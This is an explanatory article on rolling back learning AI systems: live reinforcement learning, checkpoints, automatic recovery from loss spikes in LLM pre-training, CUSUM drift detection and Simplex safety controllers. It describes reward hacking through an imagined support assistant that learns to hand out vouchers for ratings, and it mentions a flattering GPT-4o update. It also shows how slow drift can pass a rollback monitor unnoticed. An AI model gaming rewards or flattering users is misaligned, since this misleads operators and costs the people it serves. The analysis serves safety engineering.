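# Automatic rollback of AI systems and the risks of reinforcement learning on live systems

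## What a rollback restores, and what changes when the system is still learning

A rollback returns a computer system to an earlier saved version or state. When an update breaks ordinary software, the operator reinstalls the version that worked. Rollback is more complicated for machine-learning systems that keep changing while people use them. Either their developers retrain them on fresh data every few hours or weeks, or the systems adjust themselves after each interaction, and both processes can make them worse. One remedy is automatic rollback, in which a monitoring program checks for signs of trouble and restores an earlier state without waiting for a person to notice.

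How much a rollback helps depends on what the saved copy contains. A copy of a neural network contains no record of the emails the network has already sent. An imaginary online shop illustrates the difficulties. It runs a support assistant, built on a language model, that answers customers' messages and learns from the star ratings they leave afterwards.

### How a system learns from ratings

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and reward, making actions that score well more likely. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle common to most RL methods. The learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, then observes the next state and a reward, which is a single number. After some rounds, it uses the record to update its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) it follows to choose actions.

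For the shop, the state is a message such as "my parcel is late", together with the order details. Say the assistant has two possible actions: it can send a tracking link or give a £5 voucher. At the start it does each half the time, and the customers' ratings, which serve as the reward, average four stars out of five. It gives a voucher and the customer leaves five stars. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a basic method, the policy gradient, which in its simplest form changes the policy like this:

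θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α for the step size, r for the reward and b for a baseline such as the average reward. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the chosen action, a, more likely in state s. In the example, r − b is 5 − 4 = 1, and with a step size of 0.4 that one rating raises the voucher's probability from 50% to about 60%. A three-star rating for a tracking link would have raised the voucher's probability by the same amount.

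The shop wants its assistant to solve customers' problems, but it can only measure their star ratings. After a few hundred ratings, the assistant may give a voucher to nearly everyone who complains, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to, and the ratings may rise while the parcels are still missing. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system scores well on the reward without doing what its designers meant the reward to measure.

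### Simulation, logged data and live systems

The shop could have run the whole cycle against simulated customers. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives two reasons why developers of high-stakes systems usually train in simulation. A learner has to visit harmful states to learn to avoid them, which does no real harm in a simulator, and simulated experience is often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to collect. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap: a policy that stays within its safety limit in the simulator can exceed it in real use. For example, the shop's simulator probably wouldn't include customers telling their friends that complaining earns a voucher.

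The shop can also keep the learner away from customers by training it on logged data. It collects last year's conversations once, trains the assistant on them and deploys it only after training has finished. Levine and colleagues call this offline RL and say its central difficulty is distributional shift: the log records how customers responded to the old behaviour, so it is a poor guide to replies the old system never gave. Companies accept this limitation where mistakes cost money. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Meta trains its advertising-bid policy on logged data because errors in live auctions are expensive. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) gives much the same reason: random experimental bids would spend advertisers' budgets.

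When a system is trained live, its outputs affect real users, equipment or data while it learns. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, rules out live training for agents that can click buttons. It restricts their RL training to a sandbox, an isolated copy of the site, because exploration on the real site could "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m." Reward hacking is part of the risk, because a hack on a live system involves real actions. If the shop's assistant had access to refunds as well as vouchers, it could learn to pay out the company's money to get five-star ratings.

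Live learning is rarer than the literature suggests. The economics survey finds that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulator results or tests on historical data, and that companies using RL in production confine it to a narrow component of an existing system. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues for more live learning but says that most deployed RL is "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it and retrain it when performance drops. Its exceptions include the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose system for matching drivers to riders has updated itself from live results since 2021, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool and retrains models on its users' reactions every few hours.

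### The layers of state

In the RL cycle, "state" means the situation the learner faces. Engineers also use the word for everything a system carries from one moment to the next. A rollback concerns state in this wider sense, and a deployed assistant has several layers of it.

| Layer | In the shop's assistant | In a normal training checkpoint? | What can put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers inside the language model | Yes | Loading the checkpoint |
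| Optimizer memory | Running averages of past gradients, used to compute the next update | Yes | Loading the checkpoint |
| Prompts, settings and tools | Instructions on tone, the voucher limit, access to the refund system | No | A saved version of the configuration |
| Stored memories and data | Notes on customers, the log of ratings | No | A database snapshot or a reversible migration |
| The outside world | Vouchers spent, emails read, habits that customers have formed | No | Nothing directly; at best, further actions that offset the damage |

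A checkpoint is a saved copy from which a system can restart. In model training, according to *FastPersist* (2024), it holds the weights, the optimizer's memory, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the training data. In a common set-up, the weights take two bytes per parameter and the memory of Adam, a widely used optimizer, takes twelve. A checkpoint for a model with seven billion parameters is therefore about 98 gigabytes, of which the model that users talk to takes up only 14.

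Restoring those 14 is enough if the shop only wants Friday's assistant to answer messages, but not if the assistant is to resume learning. An optimizer such as Adam keeps averages from earlier steps and uses them to compute each new one, so a bad update continues to affect the averages after the weights are restored. The averages can then push the weights back toward their state before the rollback. For this reason, Barak Or (2026) argues in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* that a rollback has to restore weights and optimizer memory together.

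The layers outside the checkpoint matter more as assistants turn into agents, which plan and use tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes an agent's configuration as its model, prompts, persistent memory, tools, orchestration logic (the code that decides what runs when) and governance constraints. Everything except the model can change while the weights stay the same. If an agent writes itself a note saying "vouchers work well", it changes its own behaviour, but training checkpoints don't include that note.

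The log of ratings causes a subtler problem, because many RL methods learn from a store of past experience collected under several successive policies. If the shop restores Friday's weights and optimizer memory but keeps Monday's ratings in that store, the next training round will use the same evidence in favour of vouchers and may well produce the same behaviour again. Deleting the ratings, however, would also discard real information about what customers wanted on Monday.

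### Rollback and the other responses

Suppose Monday's update makes the assistant give a voucher to everyone who complains, and someone in finance notices by noon. People use "rollback" loosely for several things the shop might do next.

Strictly speaking, a rollback reloads Friday's version of whatever changed. A fallback moves the conversations to a different, simpler system, such as a menu of fixed answers, without restoring an earlier version of the assistant. A pause stops an activity and restores nothing. If the shop pauses the learning but not the service, the assistant keeps giving away vouchers at Monday's rate.

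A forward fix leaves Monday's version running and puts another change on top, perhaps a batch of training examples in which a late parcel gets a tracking link. The results in *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes a system that repeatedly fine-tunes small language models, suggest that this is a poor first move, even though it keeps everything else the update improved. On CLINC150, a test of sorting user requests by intent, the system added 17 examples to fix two remaining errors, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. It then went back to the earlier version instead of adding more examples. On a spam-detection task, successive fixes alternated between catching more spam and sparing more legitimate messages, and overshot each time. These are benchmarks, though, where an accuracy score immediately shows which version is better. The shop judges its assistant by star rating, and Monday's version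 has the highest rating yet.

A gate is a test that a changed version must pass before it goes into use, so it comes earlier than any of these. Tangri and Calliess built a strict one, called Dejavu, which tests a new policy using only records of the current policy in use. Dejavu reweights those records to reflect how the new policy would act. If the new policy would offer a voucher twice as often as the current one in some situation, a logged conversation in which the assistant offered one counts double, and over a longer exchange the factors multiply. From the reweighted records, Dejavu computes an upper bound on the new policy's cost in real use, and it promotes the policy only if that bound is below a fixed limit. A bad simulator can't undermine the result, because the simulator is used to produce the new policy and not to test it. The guarantee holds only if the current policy is safe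 and the new one is close enough to it that the multiplied factors stay below a known ceiling.

Restoring a saved version of the system can't recover the vouchers that customers have already spent. The shop can cancel the unspent ones and write to the people affected. These are compensating actions, which are new actions that offset an earlier one that can't be erased. Lonkar wants developers to identify irreversible actions before they switch an agent on, and to put tighter controls on them. His framework has not yet been tested on a real agent, but this advice doesn't depend on the framework's statistics.

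### Three kinds of instability

Instability means a departure from normal working that grows or persists unless something corrects it. The word covers quite different events.

Numerical divergence happens inside the training process. The loss, which measures the error that training is meant to reduce, rises sharply, and the weights may reach useless values. In a preprint, Or induced divergence in small networks by multiplying the gradients by 300 for ten steps. Without intervention, the networks recovered slowly and erratically. His controller tested each proposed update on 16 fixed examples and restored the last good snapshot if the loss rose too far above its recent average. This reduced the damage and sped up recovery. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and the fault is much cruder than natural ones, so it mainly demonstrates that the mechanism works. Numerical divergence is the easy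 case for rollback because this kind of training run has not affected anything outside the computer.

In behavioural drift, the system's behaviour changes while its metrics look normal. The voucher habit is one example. Another is the update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users. A loss monitor won't detect this kind of change, and the reward may even be rising, so somebody has to measure the behaviour itself or hear about it from users.

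Rolling back a controller restores its software, but not the physical state of the equipment it controls. If a learned controller lets the temperature in a server hall climb, the hall is just as hot after yesterday's controller is reloaded. The rollback helps only if the hall is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the available backup can return it to safe operation. After that, even a perfect restoration of the software is too late, so the rollback has to trigger while conditions still look tolerable.

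### From detection to resumption

A full rollback has five steps: detect, decide, restore, diagnose and resume. In the shop, a monitor might detect that voucher spending per conversation has doubled. A threshold or a named person determines whether that is enough to act on, and then the shop restores Friday's version. Restoration can fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports experiments with embodied agents, such as robots, under sensor noise, delayed actuators and other disturbances. Rollbacks succeeded 79.6% of the time, and task performance recovered only in part. Diagnosis is easy to skip once the service is running again, but if the shop resumes learning without changing the reward, the voucher problem will eventually return.

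Four questions bring out what matters in any particular case:

- What does the system or its operator watch?
- What triggers the response?
- What comes back?
- What stays changed?

*SOLAR* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental program that uses RL to adjust the learning rate while a language model trains. If the training loss rises above 1.5 times its moving average, the program restores the model's weights and optimizer memory from the latest safe checkpoint. By design, it does not restore the RL controller. Before the rollback, the controller receives a large penalty and one extra update so that it learns from the failure. It is hard to say how well this works, because the mechanism never fired in the main runs. Under the normal settings it fired once, after the researchers had removed the part of the reward that favours stability, and that run recovered and finished.

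### Changing often and changing rarely

Most rollbacks also discard what the system has learnt since the saved version, including what was useful. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) study how often to update a system when frequent updates deliver improvements sooner but create more chances to replace a good policy with a worse one. They set a limit on the expected number of harmful updates and compute the most valuable schedule within it. In their approximate model, the best interval between updates is inversely proportional to the square of how clearly improvement stands out from noise, so a signal half as clear requires a wait four times as long.

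The risk of error also accumulates across a gate's tests. If each test lets a dangerous policy through at most 5% of the time, the upper bound on the chance of at least one such mistake reaches 100% after twenty tests and is no longer useful. Tangri and Calliess therefore set one error budget for the system's whole lifetime and divide it among the tests in shrinking shares of a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, which add up to one. In the simplest version, each later update faces a stricter test and needs more data to pass. Dejavu reduces this effect by passing the share from a successful test on to the next one.

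Both calculations assume that conditions stay the same. Zhou and colleagues assume that every case comes from one unchanging population and that the deployed policy does not influence the data. Under those assumptions, an old policy never gets worse and only lacks later improvements. Behdin and colleagues list four reasons why an old policy might get worse, and all four would apply to the shop. Customers learn to complain because the shop gives them vouchers. Seasons and delivery firms change regardless of what the shop does. The management may decide to prioritize cost over star ratings. Customers will also ask about products that did not exist when the assistant was trained.

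Behdin and colleagues credit continued learning at Lyft with over $30 million in additional revenue a year and shorter waits for riders. Their paper is an advocacy piece built on successes, and the figures come from Lyft's own account. In that account, Lyft also acknowledges that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and it ran extensive experiments, switching between the old and new methods, before the global rollout.

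A strict rollback policy is also risky when conditions are changing, because a change in the system's surroundings can trigger a rollback even when the system has no fault. If a postal strike lowers the ratings for a month, a monitor that restores the previous version after every dip will repeatedly discard what the assistant has learnt about handling the strike.

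## Training runs that diverge and are restored from a checkpoint

Developers of large language models deal with numerical divergence during pre-training, when the model only learns to predict text. At each step, the training program gives the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusts the weights. The average error, called the loss, normally falls smoothly, and a sudden jump in it is called a loss spike.

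Many loss spikes go away without intervention. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model of text and biological sequences, reports several. Each time, the loss returned to its earlier course within a few steps, and checkpoints from before and after the spike did about equally well on held-out data. Other spikes do lasting damage. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide spikes, which can reduce benchmark scores to nearly the level of random guessing. Rolling back after every spike therefore wastes computing time, but always waiting for the loss to recover may ruin the model.

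### Why the loss jumps

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains a loss spike by comparing training to a ball moving in a channel. The ball's position represents the weights, and its height represents the loss. Each training step moves the ball in the downhill direction, and moves it further where the slope is steeper. If c is the curvature of the walls and η is the step size, one step multiplies the ball's distance from the floor of the channel by 1 − ηc. The ball approaches the floor when ηc is below 2, but when ηc is above 2, it lands higher on the opposite wall with each step and the loss rises.

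If the walls are steep at one end of the channel and gentle at the other, the bouncing also carries the ball towards the gentle end, where it settles. In a two-parameter example with a step size of 0.95, the ball can settle only where the curvature is below 2/0.95, or 2.11. The loss rises tenfold within two steps before the ball comes to rest where the curvature is 2.01.

The optimizer can also cause the overshoot. Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients, which keeps step sizes fairly even. *COPUS* (2026) attributes some spikes to a lag in this average. When the batch size and learning rate increase, the average still reflects the old gradients, so the steps are too large until it catches up. It is still not known which mechanism produces the spikes in the largest runs.

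### Restarting earlier and changing something

When Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, the loss spiked about 20 times. According to *COPUS*, the team each time restored a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch of data that had caused it.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar routine at Meta, which trained the 175-billion-parameter OPT-175B on 992 GPUs. When the loss diverged, the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. Hardware failures also forced at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones over two months.

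The team also had to choose which checkpoint to use. Meta kept the weights in a 16-bit number format in which very small gradients round to zero, so the training program multiplied the loss by a scaling factor that it adjusted during training. Divergences tended to occur when this factor collapsed and the activations (the intermediate values) of the model's last layer surged, so a checkpoint with a normal loss could still have been a bad place to restart. The team therefore picked restart points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank.

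After restoring a checkpoint, Google skipped some of the data, while Meta changed the step size. Skipping data makes sense if the data caused the spike, which is sometimes the case. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to text with almost no variety, such as one token repeated across the whole input.

Other evidence suggests that loss spikes come from the state of the model. For *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent average and restored an earlier optimizer state, but more spikes followed. They suspect that the instability lies in the weights and optimizer memory, and that removing a batch therefore doesn't fix the cause. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports spikes under several orderings of the data. A much lower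 learning rate prevented them but left the model with a higher final loss. The team eliminated the spikes by changing the architecture and shortening the optimizer's memory of squared gradients.

A team can also restart from an average of several checkpoints. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) tests this on a small model whose training was deliberately made to collapse. Training resumed from the averaged weights of three checkpoints saved before the collapse, and the new run got past the loss spike. The paper does not repeat the test on a large model because of the cost.

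### Monitors that restart a run automatically

At least two developers now detect loss spikes and restore a checkpoint automatically. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion parameters. While that model trained, a separate program checked its loss every 30 minutes. If the program found ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. Requiring ten steps in a row filters out isolated noise. If the loss met only a looser test, the program notified the engineers without restarting the run.

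The monitor could not determine how far back to roll the run. At around step 199,555, the loss rose roughly twentyfold, to about 18, and training restarted from step 199,500. Six of the attempts that followed reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked again within a few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point. Later, the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. The developers deliberately left the number of retries unlimited, because engineers can recognize from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint is suspect.

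This episode also bears on whether data causes spikes. The later attempts apparently trained on the same data as the failed ones, but they started from different weights and optimizer memory and had no spikes.

During pre-training, the largest model was rolled back past its latest checkpoint 40 times, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, just under 1% of the run. The developers looked for an early warning in gradient size and found one only in the last ten steps before a spike, but those steps may already be part of the spike.

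Fixed thresholds also need to be updated as training changes. Late in the first phase of training, the loss averaged 0.88. After the developers changed the mix of data, it was still 1.01 at step 50,000 of the second phase. The looser test is triggered by five steps above 0.95 with one above 0.99, so with unchanged settings it would have sent alerts almost constantly during a healthy run.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. Simple rollbacks let training resume but did not stop the spikes from recurring. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of several hundred subnetworks called experts. The spikes consistently coincided with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the routing seemed to make those values more extreme.

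DeepSeek's detector therefore triggers a short rollback and a temporary change in how the model trains. In this mode, the router uses slightly older weights than the rest of the network, which weakens the feedback between the two. The mode adds about 20% to training time, so the run later returns to normal training. DeepSeek also caps extreme values throughout training. Its developers say that both techniques work but that they can't fully explain why. They don't report how many rollbacks occurred, so it is hard to tell how much the rollback contributes.

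Ling's developers automated a milder response. When their system detects a spike, it skips the affected update and mixes the data back into later batches at random. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate.

### Collapse during reinforcement learning

During RL, a language model learns from answers it generates. If it starts producing only a few kinds of answer, its later training data will contain little else, and a monitor that checks for a jump in the loss may not detect the problem.

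The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* underwent entropy collapse during RL on mathematics, meaning that its choices became almost predetermined and it stopped trying alternatives that might score better. Its developers responded by alternating the training between mathematics and coding.

Mixture-of-experts models can also suffer routing collapse, in which the router sends nearly everything to a few experts. *What Broke & Why* recommends an RL algorithm called GSPO as the default remedy. Freezing the router also works but makes the model somewhat less capable. The guide suggests logging how far the routing has drifted to warn of a collapse, but lists this measure as not yet proven.

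In these cases the remedy is to change the training recipe. Developers can restore a healthy model from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, but it could collapse again if they resume training with the old recipe.

### A controller that tests every update

The monitor for the 375-billion-parameter model acts after bad updates have changed the weights. Or's controller is an attempt to catch each one before it takes effect. It repeats the following steps:

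1. The optimizer proposes new weights, θ′, and a new version of its own memory.
2. The controller measures y(θ′), the average loss of the proposed weights on 16 fixed examples. Or calls this set a probe. The optimizer never trains on it.
3. It computes v = y(θ′) − ŷ, where ŷ is a moving average of the probe losses of accepted updates.
4. If v ≤ ε, it accepts the update, saves the weights and optimizer memory together as the new safe snapshot, and moves the average to (1 − α)ŷ + αy(θ′).
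5. If v > ε, it restores both weights and memory from the last snapshot and leaves ŷ unchanged.

The tolerance ε sets how large a jump the controller accepts, and α sets how quickly the average follows new measurements.

Restoring the optimizer memory matters a good deal in Or's tests. If only the weights were restored, the artificially enlarged gradients would stay in Adam's averages. The average of squared gradients fades slowly, keeping 99.9% of its value from one step to the next under Adam's usual settings. By a rough calculation that is not in the preprint, the steps would then be dozens of times too small for the rest of the test. A team can also discard the optimizer memory. *K2-Horizon* reports doing this when the data mix changed, then raising the learning rate from almost zero over 1,000 steps.

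To test the controller, Or trained ResNet-18, a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, and a small Transformer that predicted the next character in artificial text. Each run lasted 250 steps, with the fault starting at step 120, and he repeated the experiments with 20 random seeds. Besides limiting the damage, the controller made the results vary less from seed to seed. The overall size of ResNet-18's weights also returned to normal, whereas without the controller it stayed high until the end.

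These tests provide little evidence about natural spikes or training at scale. Or reports that a simpler trigger based on training loss reacted late and often raised false alarms, but his image batches contained only 128 examples, which makes the loss noisy. The batches for the 375-billion-parameter model contained 34 million tokens, and its loss normally fluctuated by only about 0.01.

A more basic limitation is that the controller can go back by only one update, because it replaces its snapshot after every accepted update. The run that had trouble near step 199,538 had to go back about 3,500 steps. If a model has already become unstable but its probe loss still looks normal, the controller will save the unstable state as safe. Frequent snapshots of large models also require a lot of storage. At 14 bytes per parameter, the controller would have to save more than five terabytes of weights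 and optimizer memory after every accepted update to a 375-billion-parameter model.

### How a slow drift avoids the alarm

Or proves that an accepted update can't have a probe loss more than ε above the moving average. This rules out a sudden large jump, but the average can itself rise. The following arithmetic is not in his preprint. Suppose every update lands exactly ε above the average, so the controller accepts each one:

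y(θ′) = ŷ + ε

new ŷ = (1 − α)ŷ + α(ŷ + ε) = ŷ + αε

The average rises by αε at every step. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, that is 0.01 a step, or 2.5 over 250 steps. A classifier that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so a perfect image classifier could become worse than random guessing while the controller accepted every update.

Drift can go undetected even if updates don't land exactly on the limit, which they are unlikely to do. If the probe loss rises steadily by d a step, v settles at d/α, so the alarm never sounds if d is below αε, however long the rise continues. The long-run bound that Or gives is looser still, allowing the highest accepted probe loss to grow by ε a step, or 25 over the same 250 steps. A gate for self-updating agents can have the same weakness if it compares each new version only with recent ones.

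The monitor in *K2-Horizon* uses fixed thresholds, so it can't drift in this way, but it misses moderate changes. A permanent rise in the loss from 0.89 to 0.94, about four times the usual fluctuation, would set off neither of its tests.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, catches slow drift by adding up small deviations. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide to quality-control software, recommends the method for small shifts and gradual drift. The version that looks for increases keeps a running total, S, which starts at zero. After each measurement x, it computes:

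S = max(0, S + x − μ − k)

Here μ is the normal level and k is an allowance for ordinary noise. An alarm sounds when the total, S, exceeds a limit, h. A measurement slightly above normal adds a little to the total, and a long series of them eventually pushes it past the limit. The total can't fall below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later decline.

In the drift example, let μ be the probe loss at the start, with k = 0.05 and h = 0.5. The first update is 0.10 above μ and adds 0.05 to S, and the second is 0.11 above μ and adds 0.06. After six updates S is 0.45. The seventh raises it to 0.56, which is above h, and sets off the alarm. By then the moving average has risen by 0.07. It would have risen by 2.5 if the drift had run for all 250 steps.

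A lower limit catches problems sooner but raises more false alarms. The statistical software company SAS publishes a table of average run lengths, meaning the average number of measurements before an alarm. The table below shows some of its figures for k = 0.5. The values of k, h and the shifts are in standard deviations of the noise. The last row was calculated separately from the normal distribution, for a test that raises an alarm when a single measurement is more than three standard deviations above normal.

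| Test | No change (false alarm) | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 118 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| CUSUM, h = 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Single measurement above 3 | 741 | 161 | 44 | 2.0 |

With h = 5, CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the single-measurement test and detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast. The single-measurement test catches a large jump slightly faster, so an operator has reason to run both.

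Raising h by 1 makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only about two measurements. The 375-billion-parameter model trained for 450,000 steps, and a test with h = 5 at every step would have raised about 480 false alarms. If each one restarted the run from the latest checkpoint and set it back 125 steps on average, the run would have lost 60,000 steps, or 13% of its length. If the pattern in the table continues, h = 10 would give about three false alarms and still catch the same shift in about 20 steps. These figures assume independent, normally distributed measurements, but losses at neighbouring steps may be correlated, which can make false alarms more frequent.

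The operator also has to choose μ, which is awkward in pre-training because the loss is supposed to fall. If μ stays at its starting value, the test may never detect that the model has later got worse, and if μ follows the recent average, a slow rise in the loss can raise μ too. The operator could compromise by letting μ fall as the model improves but never rise without a person's approval. A system already in use has a more natural baseline. The shop, for example, could set μ to its voucher spending per conversation before learning began.

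By the time CUSUM detects a slow drift, the most recent checkpoint already contains it, so the operator needs an older one. The operator can estimate when the drift began from the last time S was zero. For the 375-billion-parameter model, the training system saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and deleted most of the older ones, but usually kept one for every 5,000 steps. To undo a drift that began long before the alarm, an operator might therefore also have to discard up to 5,000 steps of healthy training.

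## The Simplex architecture: handing control to a simple backup and taking it back

Engineers can stop a diverging training run and take their time choosing a checkpoint, but if the software steers a vehicle, the vehicle keeps moving while they decide what to do. Safety engineers therefore often add a fallback that takes over before the equipment reaches an unsafe state. A well-known example is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s.

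Sha's group designed Simplex for upgrading the software of running systems, not for machine learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a factory whose researchers had found a better process and demonstrated it in a pilot plant. The line manager blocked it because the last attempt to change the control program had stopped production. Running the program on several computers and following the majority doesn't solve this problem, because of what they call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the others outvote the new program and it has no effect, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new program makes the whole system fail.

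Simplex gives the two programs different roles instead of equal votes. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network trained by RL, performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. The baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to certify. A third component, the decision module, checks what the advanced controller proposes and passes control to the baseline when necessary.

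*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow one that is provably correct. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not alter them, then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

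When a system controls equipment, a checker can often tell whether a command leads to a state that the baseline could still handle, even if it can't tell whether the command is right. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can stabilize it.

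### The recoverable region

A decision module needs an exact definition of what the baseline can handle. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, write f(s, a) for the state that follows when a controller takes action a in state s, and β(s) for the baseline's action. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

- R contains no unsafe state.
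- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

From any state in R, the baseline can keep the system safe indefinitely. This gives the forward switching condition, under which the decision module hands control to the baseline whenever f(s, a) would fall outside R.

Safety follows by induction. When the system is in R, every action that passes the check keeps it in R, and so does every action of the baseline. A system that starts in R therefore never reaches an unsafe state. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller chooses its actions, so it holds even if that controller is badly trained or changes every day.

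Phan and colleagues illustrate the region with a rover whose baseline simply brakes as hard as possible. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Suppose it travels at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and has an obstacle 13 metres ahead. Its braking distance is 10 metres, so it is in the recoverable region. The decision module checks the next 0.2 seconds:

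| Proposed action | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Braking distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 m/s | 11 m | 10 m | Allow |
| Accelerate | 11 m/s | 10.9 m | 12.1 m | Reject |

If the advanced controller coasts once and then proposes to coast again, the second coast would leave the rover 9 metres from the obstacle, but it would need 10 to stop. The decision module switches to the baseline, which brakes from 11 metres and stops one metre short of the obstacle. At 9 metres nothing would have looked wrong yet, but braking could no longer have prevented the crash, so the module checks the state that the proposed action would lead to as well as the current one.

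The region is rarely this easy to calculate. For a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, the state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and rate of turn. Phan and colleagues compute a four-dimensional ellipsoid within which a simple baseline keeps the pendulum upright. Engineers can also avoid simulating each action by shrinking the region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, do this for a delivery robot that can move at most 5 centimetres between checks. They subtract 5 centimetres from the permitted distance to the path, so they need to check only the robot's current position.

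### Returning control

According to Phan and colleagues, early versions of Simplex kept the advanced controller off after a bad command until a person switched it on again. One mistake could leave a system with its slow controller for the rest of a mission. Returning control automatically can instead cause repeated switching. If the decision module returned control as soon as the state was recoverable, the rover would brake a little, speed up, cross the boundary and brake again. Jäger and colleagues add that switching back and forth can destabilize a system even when each controller is stable by itself.

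The condition for returning control, called the reverse switching condition, is therefore stricter than the condition for taking it away. Phan and colleagues use two versions. For the pendulum, the decision module simulates the advanced controller for ten steps and returns control only if the module would not have to intervene in that time. For a simulated rover 20 centimetres across, the condition is based on distance from obstacles. By their formulas and settings, when the rover is at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the baseline takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. It gives control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

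In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to a real pendulum controlled by a neural network. They calculate an instability index that is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The baseline takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the distance from the balance point, the pendulum has to return to within about a third of the distance to the edge before the neural network regains control.

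Jäger and colleagues use a waiting time before the baseline hands back control. They simulated the baseline from thousands of starting positions and found that the slowest recovery from inside the recoverable region took 12.45 seconds, so the baseline always keeps control for at least that long. This caution reduces speed. On a simulated course with square corners, the RL controller alone averaged 0.730 m/s but strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path, beyond the one-metre limit. The baseline alone averaged 0.490 m/s. Combined in Simplex, they averaged 0.492 m/s, which removed almost all of the RL controller's speed advantage. On a gently curving course, the combination averaged 0.543 m/s against the baseline's 0.498 and stayed slightly closer to the path.

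### Retraining while the backup is in charge

A learned controller that regains control without having changed will probably make the same mistake again. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain it while the baseline is in charge. At each step, the learned controller runs in shadow mode: it proposes an action, but the equipment follows the baseline. A simulator works out where the proposed action would have led, and the result becomes a training example with this reward:

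r = a fixed penalty, if the action would have triggered the forward switch

r = the normal performance reward, otherwise

So the learner can collect examples of bad actions without the equipment carrying them out. Its weights change only while the baseline is in control, so the policy stays fixed while it controls the equipment. Phan and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the shadow actions helped by giving more varied examples. They start with the examples from the original training and gradually replace them with new ones, which makes the policy change more smoothly.

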